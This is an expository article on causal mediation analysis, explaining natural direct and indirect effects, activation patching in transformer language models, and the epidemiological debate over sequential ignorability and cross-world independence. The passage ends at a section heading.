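# Cross-world independence and sequential ignorability in deterministic neural networks

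## What is a natural effect, and how is it computed in a network?

Causal mediation analysis is a set of methods for splitting the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Epidemiologists and social scientists developed it to study people. In an example from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), a drug acts on a disease but also gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Anyone deciding whether patients on the drug should take aspirin needs to know the drug's direct effect separately from its effect through aspirin.

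Since 2020, researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have used the same definitions. In their work, the cause is a change in the text that a language model receives, the intermediate variable is an activation (a number or vector that the model computes on the way to its answer), and the outcome is the model's prediction. In studies of people, estimating these effects requires contested assumptions, chiefly sequential ignorability and cross-world independence, but researchers who study networks usually mention neither.

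### Potential outcomes and structural equations

X is the treatment, meaning the cause under study, and Y is the outcome. The potential outcome Y(x) is the value Y would take if someone set X to x. A patient has one potential outcome with the drug, Y(1), and one without it, Y(0), and the drug's effect on that patient is the difference between them. Coman, Thoemmes and Fifield (2017), in *Causal Effects in Mediation Modeling*, point out that this definition requires both outcomes at the same time, so one of them must be contrary to fact. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A randomised trial avoids the problem for averages, because the treated group gives the average of Y(1) and the untreated group gives the average of Y(0), but it does not show the difference for any single patient.

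Structural equations describe the mechanism behind the potential outcomes. Each one computes a variable's value from the values of its direct causes. To intervene on a variable is to replace its equation with a constant and leave the other equations unchanged. Exogenous variables have no equation because their values come from outside the model. In a model of patients, they include everything that makes one patient differ from another, most of it unobserved. Pearl writes u for the values of all of one patient's exogenous variables.

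A mediator M is a variable on a causal path from X to Y, as aspirin is between the drug and the disease. M(x) is the value M takes under treatment x, and Y(x, m) is the outcome when someone sets the treatment to x and the mediator to m.

A model with two equations is enough to show how the effects work:

M = 2x

Y = x(m + 1)

The treatment is the only exogenous variable. When the treatment is x = 1, the mediator M is 2 and the outcome is 1 × (2 + 1) = 3. When it is x' = 0, M is 0 and the outcome is 0 × (0 + 1) = 0. Changing the treatment from 0 to 1 therefore raises the outcome by 3, and we want to know how much of that increase passes through M.

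### The effects and their names

One approach is to fix the mediator at some value m and change only the treatment. The resulting change in Y, Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), is the controlled direct effect. In the example it equals m + 1, so it is 1 when M is fixed at 0 and 3 when M is fixed at 2. In a linear model it would not depend on m. A controlled *indirect* effect does not exist, because no fixed value of M can shut off the direct path from X to Y.

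Pearl avoids the arbitrary choice by holding the mediator at the value it would have had under one of the two treatments. His reason is practical. Suppose the drug's manufacturer finds a way to remove the headaches and wants to know whether the drug will still work. Patients also take aspirin for other reasons, in different amounts, so the manufacturer needs the effect of the drug with each patient's aspirin held at the amount that patient would take without the drug, rather than at one fixed dose for everyone.

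Natural effects require a nested counterfactual, Y(x, M(x')), which is the outcome under treatment x with the mediator set to the value it would take under x'. In the example, Y(1, M(0)) = 1 × (0 + 1) = 1 and Y(0, M(1)) = 0 × (2 + 1) = 0.

- The total effect is Y(x) − Y(x'), here 3 − 0 = 3.
- The natural direct effect is Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x'), here 1 − 0 = 1.
- The natural indirect effect is Y(x) − Y(x, M(x')), here 3 − 1 = 2.
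- The pure indirect effect is Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x'), here 0 − 0 = 0.

The natural direct and natural indirect effects add up to the total effect in any model, because the nested counterfactual cancels in the sum. The natural and pure indirect effects both measure what happens when only the mediator changes, but here they are 2 and 0 respectively. They differ because the equation for Y multiplies m + 1 by x, so the mediator does not affect the outcome when x is 0. This difference is an interaction between treatment and mediator, and it would be zero in a linear model.

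Authors use these names differently, which causes confusion. Pearl keeps the treatment at its reference value x' and calls Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x') the "natural indirect effect". A second convention, which goes back to *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992), calls that quantity the "pure indirect effect" and reserves "natural indirect effect" for the contrast with the treatment at x. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses the second convention for neural networks, as do the definitions above. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by adding "pure" or "total" to the name of every natural effect. "Pure" means that whatever the contrast holds constant is held at its untreated value, and "total" means that it is held at its treated value.

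| Contrast | Value in the example | Name as defined above | Pearl's name | Name with "pure" or "total" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(x) − Y(x') | 3 | total effect | total effect | total effect |
| Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x') | 1 | natural direct effect | natural direct effect | pure natural direct effect |
| Y(x) − Y(x, M(x')) | 2 | natural indirect effect | minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change | total natural indirect effect |
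| Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x') | 0 | pure indirect effect | natural indirect effect | pure natural indirect effect |

In Pearl's terminology, moving from 0 to 1 has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 0, which do not add up to the total effect of 3. By Pearl's theorem, the total effect equals the direct effect of the change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, here 1 − (−2) = 3.

Pearl describes a patient for whom the choice matters. This patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only when aspirin is present. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient takes no aspirin when untreated, and the drug does nothing without it. If aspirin alone also does nothing for the disease, the pure indirect effect is zero, and the natural indirect effect is the patient's entire recovery.

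### A network as a system of equations

A language model takes in a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Most such models are transformers, which keep a vector of numbers for each token and update it in a series of layers. A layer typically contains an attention block, whose parallel units, called attention heads, carry information from one token's position to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position. Both add their outputs to the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues stress that information from earlier layers can therefore always reach later ones without going through any given component. As with the aspirin, some of the input's effect may pass through the component, and some can always go around it.

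A deterministic network matches a set of structural equations exactly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a deterministic causal model as a set of variables with one function for each, and omits probability because the networks it covers are deterministic. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, the equations have a single solution. The input variables, which some authors call exogenous, depend on no other variables. Geiger and colleagues add that researchers can measure and manipulate every small variable in a network with perfect precision, which they can't do when studying the weather, brains or economies.

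The researcher chooses which part of the network to treat as the mediator. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the candidates: a single neuron (one coordinate of an activation vector), a group of neurons, an attention head, the output of a whole layer, or a direction in activation space that doesn't align with any single neuron. Neurons and heads are built into the network, so a researcher can in principle go through them one by one. Finding a direction requires an extra tool, such as a classifier or an autoencoder trained on the network's activations.

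### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching is the standard way to compute these effects in a network. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains it with subject-verb agreement. The receiving input x is "The manager", which calls for "is". The donor input x' is "The managers", which calls for "are". The outcome Y measures how strongly the model prefers one verb to the other, usually as the difference between their logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities). The procedure for one attention head is as follows.

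1. Run the network on the donor input, "The managers".
2. Store the activation of the head. This is M(x').
3. Run the network on the receiving input, "The manager".
4. When the computation reaches the head, overwrite its activation with the stored one.
5. Let the remaining layers finish and read the output.

After the activation is overwritten, the receiving run outputs Y(x, M(x')). Overwriting replaces the head's equation with a constant, which is what an intervention on a mediator means. The constant is the value the network computed for the head on the donor input, and every other component still runs its own equation, starting from x. In the two-equation model, the donor run with x' = 0 gives M = 0. The receiving run with x = 1 would give M = 2, but the researcher overwrites the 2 with the stored 0, so the output is 1 × (0 + 1) = 1. An ordinary run on x gives Y(x) = 3, so the natural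 indirect effect is 3 − 1 = 2.

Researchers also overwrite activations with zero or with their average over many texts, but this does not produce a natural effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues observe that no input produces the average activation, so a pure indirect effect is undefined for it. Both kinds of experiment measure Y(x, m) for an m that the experimenter chose, so they are related to the controlled effects.

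Patching can go in two directions. Interpretability researchers call the input on which the model shows the behaviour of interest "clean" (x) and the altered input "corrupted" (x'). In *noising*, they run the model on the clean input and patch in an activation from the corrupted one. In *denoising*, they run it on the corrupted input and patch in a clean activation. Noising gives Y(x, M(x')) and hence the natural indirect effect, while denoising gives Y(x', M(x)) and hence the pure indirect effect. In the example, noising lowers the output from 3 to 1, while denoising leaves it at 0. Even with the experiment run correctly, a researcher who only denoised would conclude that M plays no part in the behaviour, while one who only noised would attribute two thirds of the total effect to M.

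### How mediation analysis came to language models

Mueller and colleagues trace the idea of forcing neurons on or off to work from 2017 and 2018, and credit *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) with making causal methods widely popular. Vig and colleagues looked for the parts of GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019, that carry gender bias. They gave the model prompts such as "The nurse said that" and used the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she" as the outcome. In their worked example, these probabilities are 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

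They measured a neuron's indirect effect by keeping "nurse" in the prompt and setting the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man". Following Pearl, they called this effect the natural indirect effect. With "man" as the treatment, it is a pure indirect effect, expressed on a proportional scale.

The bias was concentrated in a few attention heads. In the small version of GPT-2, on sentences that test whom a pronoun refers to, patching 10 heads had as large an effect as patching all 144. On the profession prompts, the indirect effects of the small model's neurons summed to 4.0 when measured separately, but the indirect effect was 112.3 when Vig and colleagues patched all the neurons together. For attention heads, they found that the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect, and they noted that nothing guarantees this in a nonlinear model. In the two-equation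 example, the direct and indirect effects do not add up to the total.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2026) describe patching and its derivatives as the field's de facto standard for attributing behaviour to components, ranking components and evaluating circuits (subnetworks that carry out a particular task). They name noising as the current default and cite work from 2023 to 2025 that uses it. Much of today's patching therefore measures a different indirect effect from the one in the study that popularised the method, often under the same name.

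### The puzzle

The nested counterfactual is very hard to determine in people. Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome of a patient who takes the drug together with the amount of aspirin that the same patient would have taken without the drug. Pearl explains that a two-group trial cannot supply this outcome, however well the experimenters randomise, because they can learn how much aspirin patients take in one condition only by putting them in it, and those patients are then unavailable for the other. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, where each participant goes through both conditions in turn, cannot separate direct and indirect effects without special assumptions. The assumptions that epidemiologists add concern combinations of conditions that no patient ever experiences together, and Naimi and colleagues (2014) reviewed a long technical dispute over them.

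In a network, a researcher can compute the same quantity with two runs, one on the donor input and one on the receiving input. Vig and colleagues wrote that the fundamental problem of causal inference does not arise for a trained model, since a researcher can obtain the output for the same sentence under any intervention. They did not take up the literature on identifying assumptions. Their argument applies to a single sentence in a deterministic network. It leaves open whether the epidemiologists' assumptions hold in such a network or are unnecessary there, and the answer depends on exactly what those assumptions are.

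## What do sequential ignorability and cross-world independence assume?

Sequential ignorability and cross-world independence rule out certain dependences between patients' treatments, mediators and potential outcomes. Under these assumptions, the data from a study determine the average of a nested counterfactual, even though no patient experiences that counterfactual.

### Identified effects and three kinds of knowledge

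Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, call an effect identified when stated assumptions make it equal to some function of the distribution of the observed data. A perfect randomised trial, for example, identifies the average total effect. If an effect is not identified, two populations can have the same distribution of observed data but different effects, so recruiting more patients would not determine the effect.

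The kind of data the researcher has also matters. In *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2021) distinguish three kinds of knowledge about a system. In their example of exercise, cholesterol and heart disease, passive observation shows how often people who exercise have low cholesterol and healthy hearts. An experiment shows what happens when someone assigns people to exercise, or sets their cholesterol by other means. The structural equations and the distribution of the exogenous variables determine everything that observations and experiments could show, and what would have happened to the same person under different conditions.

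Unlimited observations are not enough to answer every question about experiments, nor are unlimited experiments enough to answer every question about counterfactuals. Natural effects are counterfactual quantities, so a researcher who has only observations and experiments must add assumptions to identify them.

### Sequential ignorability in full

Nguyen and colleagues use a fictional programme for people who have both bipolar disorder and a chronic medical problem. It teaches patients to manage their conditions and later gives them a case manager. A is 1 for patients in the programme and 0 for patients in usual care. (A, a and a' correspond to X, x and x' in the definitions of the effects.) The mediator M is how well the patient manages psychiatric symptoms after three months, and the outcome Y is quality of life after 18 months. The covariates C are recorded characteristics that the treatment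 does not affect, such as age, income, diagnoses and initial quality of life. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", so A ⊥ Y | C means that among patients with the same covariates, knowing A gives no information about Y.

*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) defines sequential ignorability as two independence conditions and two positivity conditions. These conditions must hold for every covariate value c, every mediator value m, and all a and a' in {0, 1}.

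- Treatment ignorability: {Y(a', m), M(a)} ⊥ A | C = c
- Mediator ignorability: Y(a', m) ⊥ M(a) | A = a, C = c
- Treatment positivity: P(A = a | C = c) > 0
- Mediator positivity: P(M(a) = m | A = a, C = c) > 0

Treatment ignorability requires that, among patients with the same covariates C, entry to the programme is independent of how well they would manage their symptoms under either treatment and of the quality of life they would have under any combination of treatment and symptom management. Randomising entry guarantees this. Without randomisation, the condition fails if patients with a better initial quality of life enrol more often and C does not include it.

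Mediator ignorability applies within one treatment group. Among patients in the programme with the same covariates C, those who manage their symptoms well and those who manage them badly must have the same distribution of potential quality of life at any given level of symptom management. This must hold for their quality of life in the programme and, when a and a' differ, for the quality of life they would have had in usual care. In effect, the mediator is random once we know the treatment and the covariates. The condition fails if patients who are confident about looking after their health manage their symptoms better and also live better for other reasons, and C omits that confidence. Randomising entry to the programme does not guarantee either part of the condition.

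Treatment positivity requires that patients with any given covariates have some chance of entering the programme and some chance of receiving usual care. It fails if patients who cannot travel to the group sessions never enrol. Mediator positivity requires every level of symptom management to have positive probability (or density, if M is continuous) in both treatment groups at every covariate value. It fails if the programme works so well that nobody in it manages symptoms badly. Nguyen and colleagues point out that researchers can check positivity, but not the independence conditions, against their data.

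Imai and colleagues show that without assuming mediator ignorability, an experiment that randomises only the treatment cannot determine even the sign of the average indirect effect when the mediator and the outcome each take only two values. The data confine the effect to a range that always includes zero. They also reanalysed a 1997 experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, which randomly assigned 136 students to watch a newscast that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a free speech issue or as a threat to public order. The experimenters could not randomise the mediator, which was the students' concern for public order, and a student's political ideology might affect both that concern and tolerance of the Klan.

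Imai and colleagues examined how badly mediator ignorability would have to fail before the indirect effect could be zero. They sorted students into types by their potential outcomes, then let the share of each type differ between students in the same treatment group who had different mediator values. A difference of about two percentage points was enough. The estimates had looked quite robust in their linear model, and the researchers suggest that much of the apparent evidence in such analyses may come from the assumed form of the equations.

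### Pearl's conditions and the list of four

Pearl's conditions from 2001 look different. As Imai and colleagues restate them, the researcher must be able to identify two distributions at each covariate value, by whatever method: that of Y(a, m) and that of M(a'). The remaining condition is cross-world independence:

Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a') | C

Among patients with the same covariates, cross-world independence with a = 1 and a' = 0 requires that how well a patient would manage symptoms in usual care gives no information about the quality of life the same patient would have in the programme at any given level of symptom management. The two counterfactuals belong to different "worlds" because the patient is in usual care in one and in the programme in the other.

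Sequential ignorability implies cross-world independence. Mediator ignorability makes Y(a, m) and M(a') independent among patients with the same covariates whose actual treatment is a'. By treatment ignorability, this pair of counterfactuals has the same joint distribution in both treatment groups, so the independence holds for everyone with those covariates. The converse can fail, but Imai and colleagues regard the difference as technical. If treatment is random given the covariates and the researcher wants both indirect effects, the two sets of conditions are equivalent. Imai and colleagues prefer sequential ignorability because it is easier to judge whether a mediator is as good as random than whether two counterfactuals are independent.

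A third formulation lists four "no confounding" conditions. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, gives such a list, and Nguyen and colleagues give one with a more careful third entry:

- No treatment–outcome confounding: A ⊥ Y(a, m) | C
- No treatment–mediator confounding: A ⊥ M(a') | C
- No mediator–outcome confounding: M ⊥ Y(a, m) | A = a, C
- Cross-world independence: Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a') | C

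The three no-confounding conditions, with positivity, are enough to identify the two distributions that Pearl requires. Randomising the treatment rules out treatment–outcome and treatment–mediator confounding.

Ding states the mediator–outcome condition without restricting it to patients whose treatment is a. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018) point out in *Graphical models for mediation analysis* that an unrestricted version also applies to patients whose treatment is a', whose observed mediator is M(a'). The condition therefore already contains a cross-world statement.

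### The mediation formula, line by line

The derivation also uses consistency, which links potential values to observed ones. For a patient whose treatment is a, the observed mediator is M(a), and if that mediator equals m, the observed outcome is Y(a, m). Consistency also implies that if M(a') = m for some patient, then the nested counterfactual Y(a, M(a')) equals Y(a, m) for that patient. As Imai and colleagues note, the outcome must therefore not depend on how the mediator came to have its value. The assumption would fail if good symptom management helped patients less when someone imposed it than when they achieved it themselves.

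The derivation starts from E[Y(a, M(a')) | c], the average nested counterfactual among patients with a fixed covariate value c. After the vertical bar, a, m and c are short for A = a, M = m and C = c. Each line below equals the one before it.

1. Σ_m E[Y(a, M(a')) | M(a') = m, c] P(M(a') = m | c). This splits the patients by the value of M(a') and uses only the rules of probability.
2. Σ_m E[Y(a, m) | M(a') = m, c] P(M(a') = m | c). **Consistency** of the nested counterfactual.
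3. Σ_m E[Y(a, m) | c] P(M(a') = m | c). **Cross-world independence.**
4. Σ_m E[Y(a, m) | a, c] P(M(a') = m | c). **No treatment–outcome confounding**, with **positivity** of treatment a.
5. Σ_m E[Y(a, m) | a, m, c] P(M(a') = m | c). **No mediator–outcome confounding**, with **positivity** of the mediator value m under treatment a.
6. Σ_m E[Y | a, m, c] P(M(a') = m | c). **Consistency** of the outcome.
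7. Σ_m E[Y | a, m, c] P(M(a') = m | a', c). **No treatment–mediator confounding**, with **positivity** of treatment a'.
8. Σ_m E[Y | a, m, c] P(m | a', c). **Consistency** of the mediator.

Averaging over the covariates gives the mediation formula:

E[Y(a, M(a'))] = Σ_c Σ_m E[Y | a, m, c] P(m | a', c) P(c)

Every term on the right-hand side depends only on the observed data. Imai and colleagues prove the same formula by using mediator ignorability twice. It replaces step 3 when applied to patients with treatment a', and step 5 when applied to patients with treatment a.

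Suppose all patients have the same covariates. In the programme, average quality of life is 70 for patients who manage their symptoms well and 50 for the others. The share who manage well is 80% in the programme and 30% in usual care. The formula takes the outcomes from the programme and the shares from usual care, so E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50 = 56. The actual average in the programme is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66. The natural indirect effect is therefore 66 − 56 = 10.

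Step 5 needs a weaker positivity assumption than the one Imai and colleagues make. As Nguyen and colleagues emphasise, it requires only that the mediator values that occur under a' also occur under a. Suppose symptom management ranges from 0 to 10 in the programme but only from 0 to 6 in usual care. The data can then identify E[Y(1, M(0))], because every level from 0 to 6 occurs in the programme. They cannot identify E[Y(0, M(1))], because nobody in usual care scores above 6, so there are no outcomes to average at those levels. The natural indirect effect can therefore be identified here, but the pure indirect effect cannot.

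### Why randomising the mediator is not enough

Ding notes that an experimenter who could randomise both the treatment and the mediator would secure the three no-confounding conditions, but that no physical experiment can secure cross-world independence. Steen and Vansteelandt explain that experiments can't show which values of Y(a, m) go with which values of M(a') in the same patients. Setting treatment to a and mediator to m gives only the distribution of Y(a, m), and setting treatment to a' gives only the distribution of M(a').

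The nested counterfactual depends on exactly that. Correa and colleagues prove a general theorem for rewriting nested counterfactuals, which in this case gives

P(Y(a, M(a')) = y) = Σ_m P(Y(a, m) = y, M(a') = m)

The right-hand side contains the joint probability of two counterfactuals under different treatments.

An invented example based on Pearl's drug-and-aspirin example shows how large the gap can be. At each of two clinics, North and South, nobody recovers without the drug. Half the patients are "responsive", meaning that on the drug they recover only if they take aspirin. The other half are "sensitive", meaning that on the drug they recover only if they don't take aspirin. When patients on the drug choose for themselves whether to take aspirin, three quarters of each type take it. Without the drug, half of all patients take aspirin. At North these are the responsive patients, and at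 South they are the sensitive ones.

| Quantity | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery on the drug when the experimenter gives aspirin | 50% | 50% |
| Recovery on the drug when the experimenter withholds aspirin | 50% | 50% |
| Recovery on the drug when patients choose | 50% | 50% |
| Aspirin use on the drug | 75% | 75% |
| Aspirin use without the drug | 50% | 50% |
| Recovery on the drug with the aspirin each patient would take without it | 100% | 0% |

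If each patient goes through only one condition, no experiment on the drug and aspirin can distinguish the clinics. The three no-confounding conditions and positivity hold at both, and only step 3 of the derivation fails. The mediation formula gives 50% at both clinics, but the true values are 100% at North and 0% at South, so the natural indirect effect is −50 percentage points at North and +50 at South.

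If doctors could recognise the two types before treatment, they could include type among the covariates. Within one type at one clinic, all patients make the same choice about aspirin when they are off the drug, so M(0) is constant and cross-world independence holds. Anyone who knew the structural equations and each patient's type could also compute M(0) and put it into the equation for Y to get the outcome.

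### Confounders that the treatment affects

Researchers usually justify cross-world independence by an argument about structural equations. Steen and Vansteelandt give each variable an error term ε, which stands for its unobserved causes. At a fixed covariate value c, the two counterfactuals are

M(a') = f_M(a', c, ε_M)

Y(a, m) = f_Y(a, m, c, ε_Y)

Since a, a', m and c are fixed, only the errors vary between patients. Pearl's independent-error model assumes that ε_M and ε_Y are independent, so M(a') and Y(a, m) are independent too. Robins's single-world model assumes independences only among counterfactuals under one joint intervention, so it does not imply cross-world independence. Epidemiologists dispute which model is credible.

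The argument changes if the mediator is instead how effectively the patient uses medical services after 12 months. Symptom management, now called L, affects both service use and quality of life, and the programme affects L. It is therefore a mediator–outcome confounder that the treatment affects. Leaving out the covariates for brevity, the equations become

M(a') = f_M(a', L(a'), ε_M)

Y(a, m) = f_Y(a, m, L(a), ε_Y)

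L(a) and L(a') have the same error term, ε_L, which might include a patient's unrecorded aptitude for managing symptoms. A patient with more aptitude would manage better both in the programme and in usual care, so M(a') and Y(a, m) are generally dependent even when all the errors are mutually independent. Measuring L does not solve the problem, because Steen and Vansteelandt show that the calculation would need the joint distribution of L(a) and L(a'), and only one of them can be observed for each patient.

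In the independent-error model, cross-world independence holds conditional on covariates that remove mediator–outcome confounding, provided the treatment affects none of them. It usually fails when the treatment affects a mediator–outcome confounder. This is why "no mediator–outcome confounder affected by treatment" often appears as the fourth condition instead of cross-world independence.

Cross-world independence is not the same as the absence of a confounder that the treatment affects. At North and South, the patients' type exists before treatment and the drug does not change it, so there is no such confounder, yet cross-world independence fails. Conversely, Nguyen and colleagues describe a special case in which cross-world independence can hold despite such a confounder. Suppose symptom management affects service use only in the programme. Service use in usual care, M(0), then does not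 depend on L(0), so the link between Y(1, m) and M(0) through ε_L disappears. The researcher must still adjust for L when estimating outcomes in the programme. The link would also disappear if the treatment and covariates fixed L exactly, because L(a) and L(a') would then be constants within each covariate group.

The conditions also differ in what evidence could be relevant to them. A randomised trial can show whether the programme changes symptom management, but not how a patient's service use in usual care relates to that same patient's quality of life in the programme.

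Even if cross-world independence fails, other assumptions may identify the effect. Steen and Vansteelandt consider a case where an unmeasured variable affects both the mediator M and the outcome Y, so step 3 fails. If the treatment affects M only through a variable L, and L affects Y only through M, then L can replace M in the formula. This argument still relies on the independent-error model.

Robins instead assumed, as Imai and colleagues describe, that a given patient's controlled direct effect is the same at every m. The natural direct effect then equals the controlled one, so an experiment that sets both treatment and mediator gives its average. This assumption fails in the two-equation model, where the controlled direct effect depends on m.

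## Why is cross-world independence disputed in epidemiology?

Epidemiologists disagree about whether a researcher may assume cross-world independence, though they agree on what it means and what follows from it. Critics object that no feasible study of people could show the assumption to be false. Defenders answer that knowledge of how a treatment works can support the assumption even without such a study. The dispute goes back to 1992 and continues.

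### An assumption that trials cannot test

Robins and Greenland introduced pure and total effects in 1992. According to Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, Robins and Greenland concluded that estimating these effects would require cross-world independence, and that checking this assumption would require a crossover trial without carryover effects.

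In the drug-and-aspirin example, such a trial would begin with a period without the drug, in which the researchers record how much aspirin each patient takes, M(0). They would then return each patient to exactly the same state as at the start, give the drug with a chosen dose of aspirin, m, and record Y(1, m). This would give them both values for the same patient, but such a reset is rarely possible. For example, a patient who recovers in the first period cannot recover again in the second.

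Patients cannot be reset and observed again under the other treatment, so each patient supplies only one of the two values that cross-world independence relates, however large the sample. Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky (2025), in *Mediated probabilities of causation*, say that even a randomised experiment cannot enforce the assumption. Liu, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis*, conclude that nobody can falsify findings that depend on it.

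Pearl included cross-world independence among his 2001 conditions. Steen and Vansteelandt describe it as the missing link between an experiment that sets both the treatment and the mediator and one that sets only the treatment.

Robins returned to the subject in a 2003 chapter on the semantics of causal graphs. *Mediation misgivings* (Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose, 2014) cites that chapter and the 1992 paper for the view that natural effects do not correspond to any public health action, because no randomised trial can estimate them.

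The statistician Philip Dawid objected more generally that a theory is not scientific if it makes predictions that no experiment can check. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, cite a 2000 paper of his as an example of this view, which they associate with the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. Cross-world independence lets a researcher calculate the natural direct effect from observed data, but no experiment on the treatment, mediator and outcome can check the result.

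Some causal models avoid the problem by leaving out counterfactuals. They describe how an intervention changes the distribution of outcomes, without assuming that each patient has a definite outcome under a treatment they did not receive. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2006) take this approach in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*. They accept a natural direct effect as empirically meaningful only if the researcher explains how to carry out the interventions it refers to. In their version, the mediator is drawn at random from its distribution under the baseline treatment, an idea others later developed into randomised interventional effects.

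### Two models that agree on every experiment

The technical dispute is between Pearl's independent-error model and Robins's single-world model. If the treatment is randomised and there are no covariates, a patient's error term ε_M determines both M(0) and M(1), and ε_Y determines the outcome Y(a, m) for every combination of treatment a and mediator value m.

In the independent-error model, ε_M and ε_Y are independent, so the pair of mediator values gives no information about any of the outcomes. The single-world model has weaker conditions, which Andrews and Didelez write as follows:

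- M(a) ⊥ A
- Y(a, m) ⊥ A
- Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a) | A = a

The third condition uses the same a throughout, so the two error terms may be dependent as long as the dependence never links the mediator and the outcome under the same treatment.

| Pair of counterfactuals | Independent-error model | Single-world model |
|---|---|---|
| Y(0, m) and M(0) | independent | independent |
| Y(1, m) and M(1) | independent | independent |
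| Y(1, m) and M(0) | independent | may be dependent |
| Y(0, m) and M(1) | independent | may be dependent |

Steen and Vansteelandt point out that experiments could, in principle, check the single-world restrictions. An experimenter could give a patient the drug, note the dose of aspirin the patient was about to take, and substitute another dose. This would reveal M(1) and Y(1, m) in the same patient, but not M(0), because the patient is already on the drug.

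The two models make the same predictions for every experiment on the treatment and mediator. In both, P(M(a) = m) equals P(m | a), and P(Y(a, m) = y) equals P(y | a, m). These two distributions determine the results of setting the treatment alone or together with the mediator, but not the average of Y(1, M(0)). Only the independent-error model determines that average.

The North and South clinics both satisfy the single-world model, because three quarters of each type of patient take aspirin when on the drug, and nobody recovers without the drug. But they violate the independent-error model, because a patient's type determines both aspirin use without the drug and the response to aspirin on the drug. A researcher who adopted the independent-error model would correctly predict the results of every trial at both clinics but get the natural effects wrong.

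Robins and Richardson construct an example with the same property. They conclude that no intervention on the variables in the graph could refute the researcher's belief in the independent-error model or her belief that her estimate of the natural direct effect is valid.

### Can knowledge of mechanisms support the assumption?

Pearl argued that researchers can meaningfully defend an independence between counterfactuals only by stating it in terms of structural equations. It is easier to ask why patients take aspirin, why the disease responds to treatment in some of them, and whether any factor contributes to both than to judge directly whether Y(1, m) is independent of M(0). If patients without the drug take aspirin only for sports injuries, and the response to the drug depends only on a liver enzyme unrelated to injuries, a pharmacologist has a reason to treat the error terms in the equations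 as independent.

Robins and Richardson describe a philosophical position that would favour Pearl's model, although Pearl argued for it differently. On this position, counterfactuals of different variables can be dependent only because the variables have common causes, and those causes belong in the model. At North and South, the missing common cause is the patients' type.

Critics can accept this and still ask how anyone would find out that a common cause was missing. An experiment can detect ordinary confounding. If health-conscious patients take more aspirin and also recover more often, patients who choose aspirin will do better than patients who are given it by an experimenter. At North and South, half the patients recover in both cases, so this comparison does not reveal that type matters. Without a suitable crossover trial, as Andrews and Didelez note, a researcher needs detailed knowledge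 of the biological mechanisms. Failing to find a common cause in trial data is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Pearl also responded to the demand for an experiment by describing a scenario in which the natural direct effect equals the result of a randomised trial. This seems to contradict the claim that no trial can reveal the effect. Robins and Richardson explained this by showing that the scenario contains variables missing from the original graph, and that the trial intervenes on those variables. Later authors developed this idea into separable effects. Whether such a trial is possible depends on the treatment. Robins and Richardson found Pearl's intervention scientifically plausible, but described a modified scenario in which the required intervention is more controversial.

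They do not accept the strict form of the critics' position either. Some experiments that could check ordinary causal claims are infeasible or unethical. The experiments that researchers do run require further assumptions, for example that the people in the trial resemble the population of interest and that the intervention changes only what it is meant to change, which nobody can test. These points make the division between testable and untestable causal claims less sharp. Even so, an ordinary causal claim implies a result for some experiment on the variables in the graph, while a claim about the average natural effect generally does not.

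### Usefulness for policy

Naimi and colleagues raise another objection, which would remain even if researchers could verify cross-world independence. Women on hormone replacement therapy see doctors more often and have more mammograms, so their doctors detect more breast cancers. An epidemiologist might want to know how much of the excess is due to the extra screening. A health authority can offer mammograms to a defined group of women, but it cannot give each woman who is not on the therapy exactly the screening she would have had on it. Naimi and colleagues conclude that natural effects cannot be a basis for policy, and they recommend controlled direct effects instead.

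They also examine how advocates informally describe natural effects, such as "freezing" the mediator at its untreated value. They argue that anyone who explains how to freeze a mediator ends up adding a variable between the treatment and the mediator and setting it to a chosen value. The effect is then a controlled direct effect in a larger graph.

Naimi and colleagues make a less convincing argument about regression models in which treatment and mediator interact. In these models, the formula for the natural direct effect includes a product of the two treatment values, which they regard as a sign that the effect combines two worlds. The same product appears in the two-equation model, where the natural direct effect is (x − x')(2x' + 1), but the effect is still a definite number that anyone who knows the equations can calculate. The product shows that the effect refers to two treatments.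 The difficulty in studies of people is that the equations are unknown.

Defenders reply that natural effects help researchers understand mechanisms even when they do not correspond to a policy. Naimi and colleagues doubt that an analysis without clear consequences for action is much use in epidemiology. But the controlled effects they recommend do not help someone who wants to know how much of an effect passes through the mediator, because controlled effects have no indirect counterpart.

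### Knee surgery and a hypothetical gene

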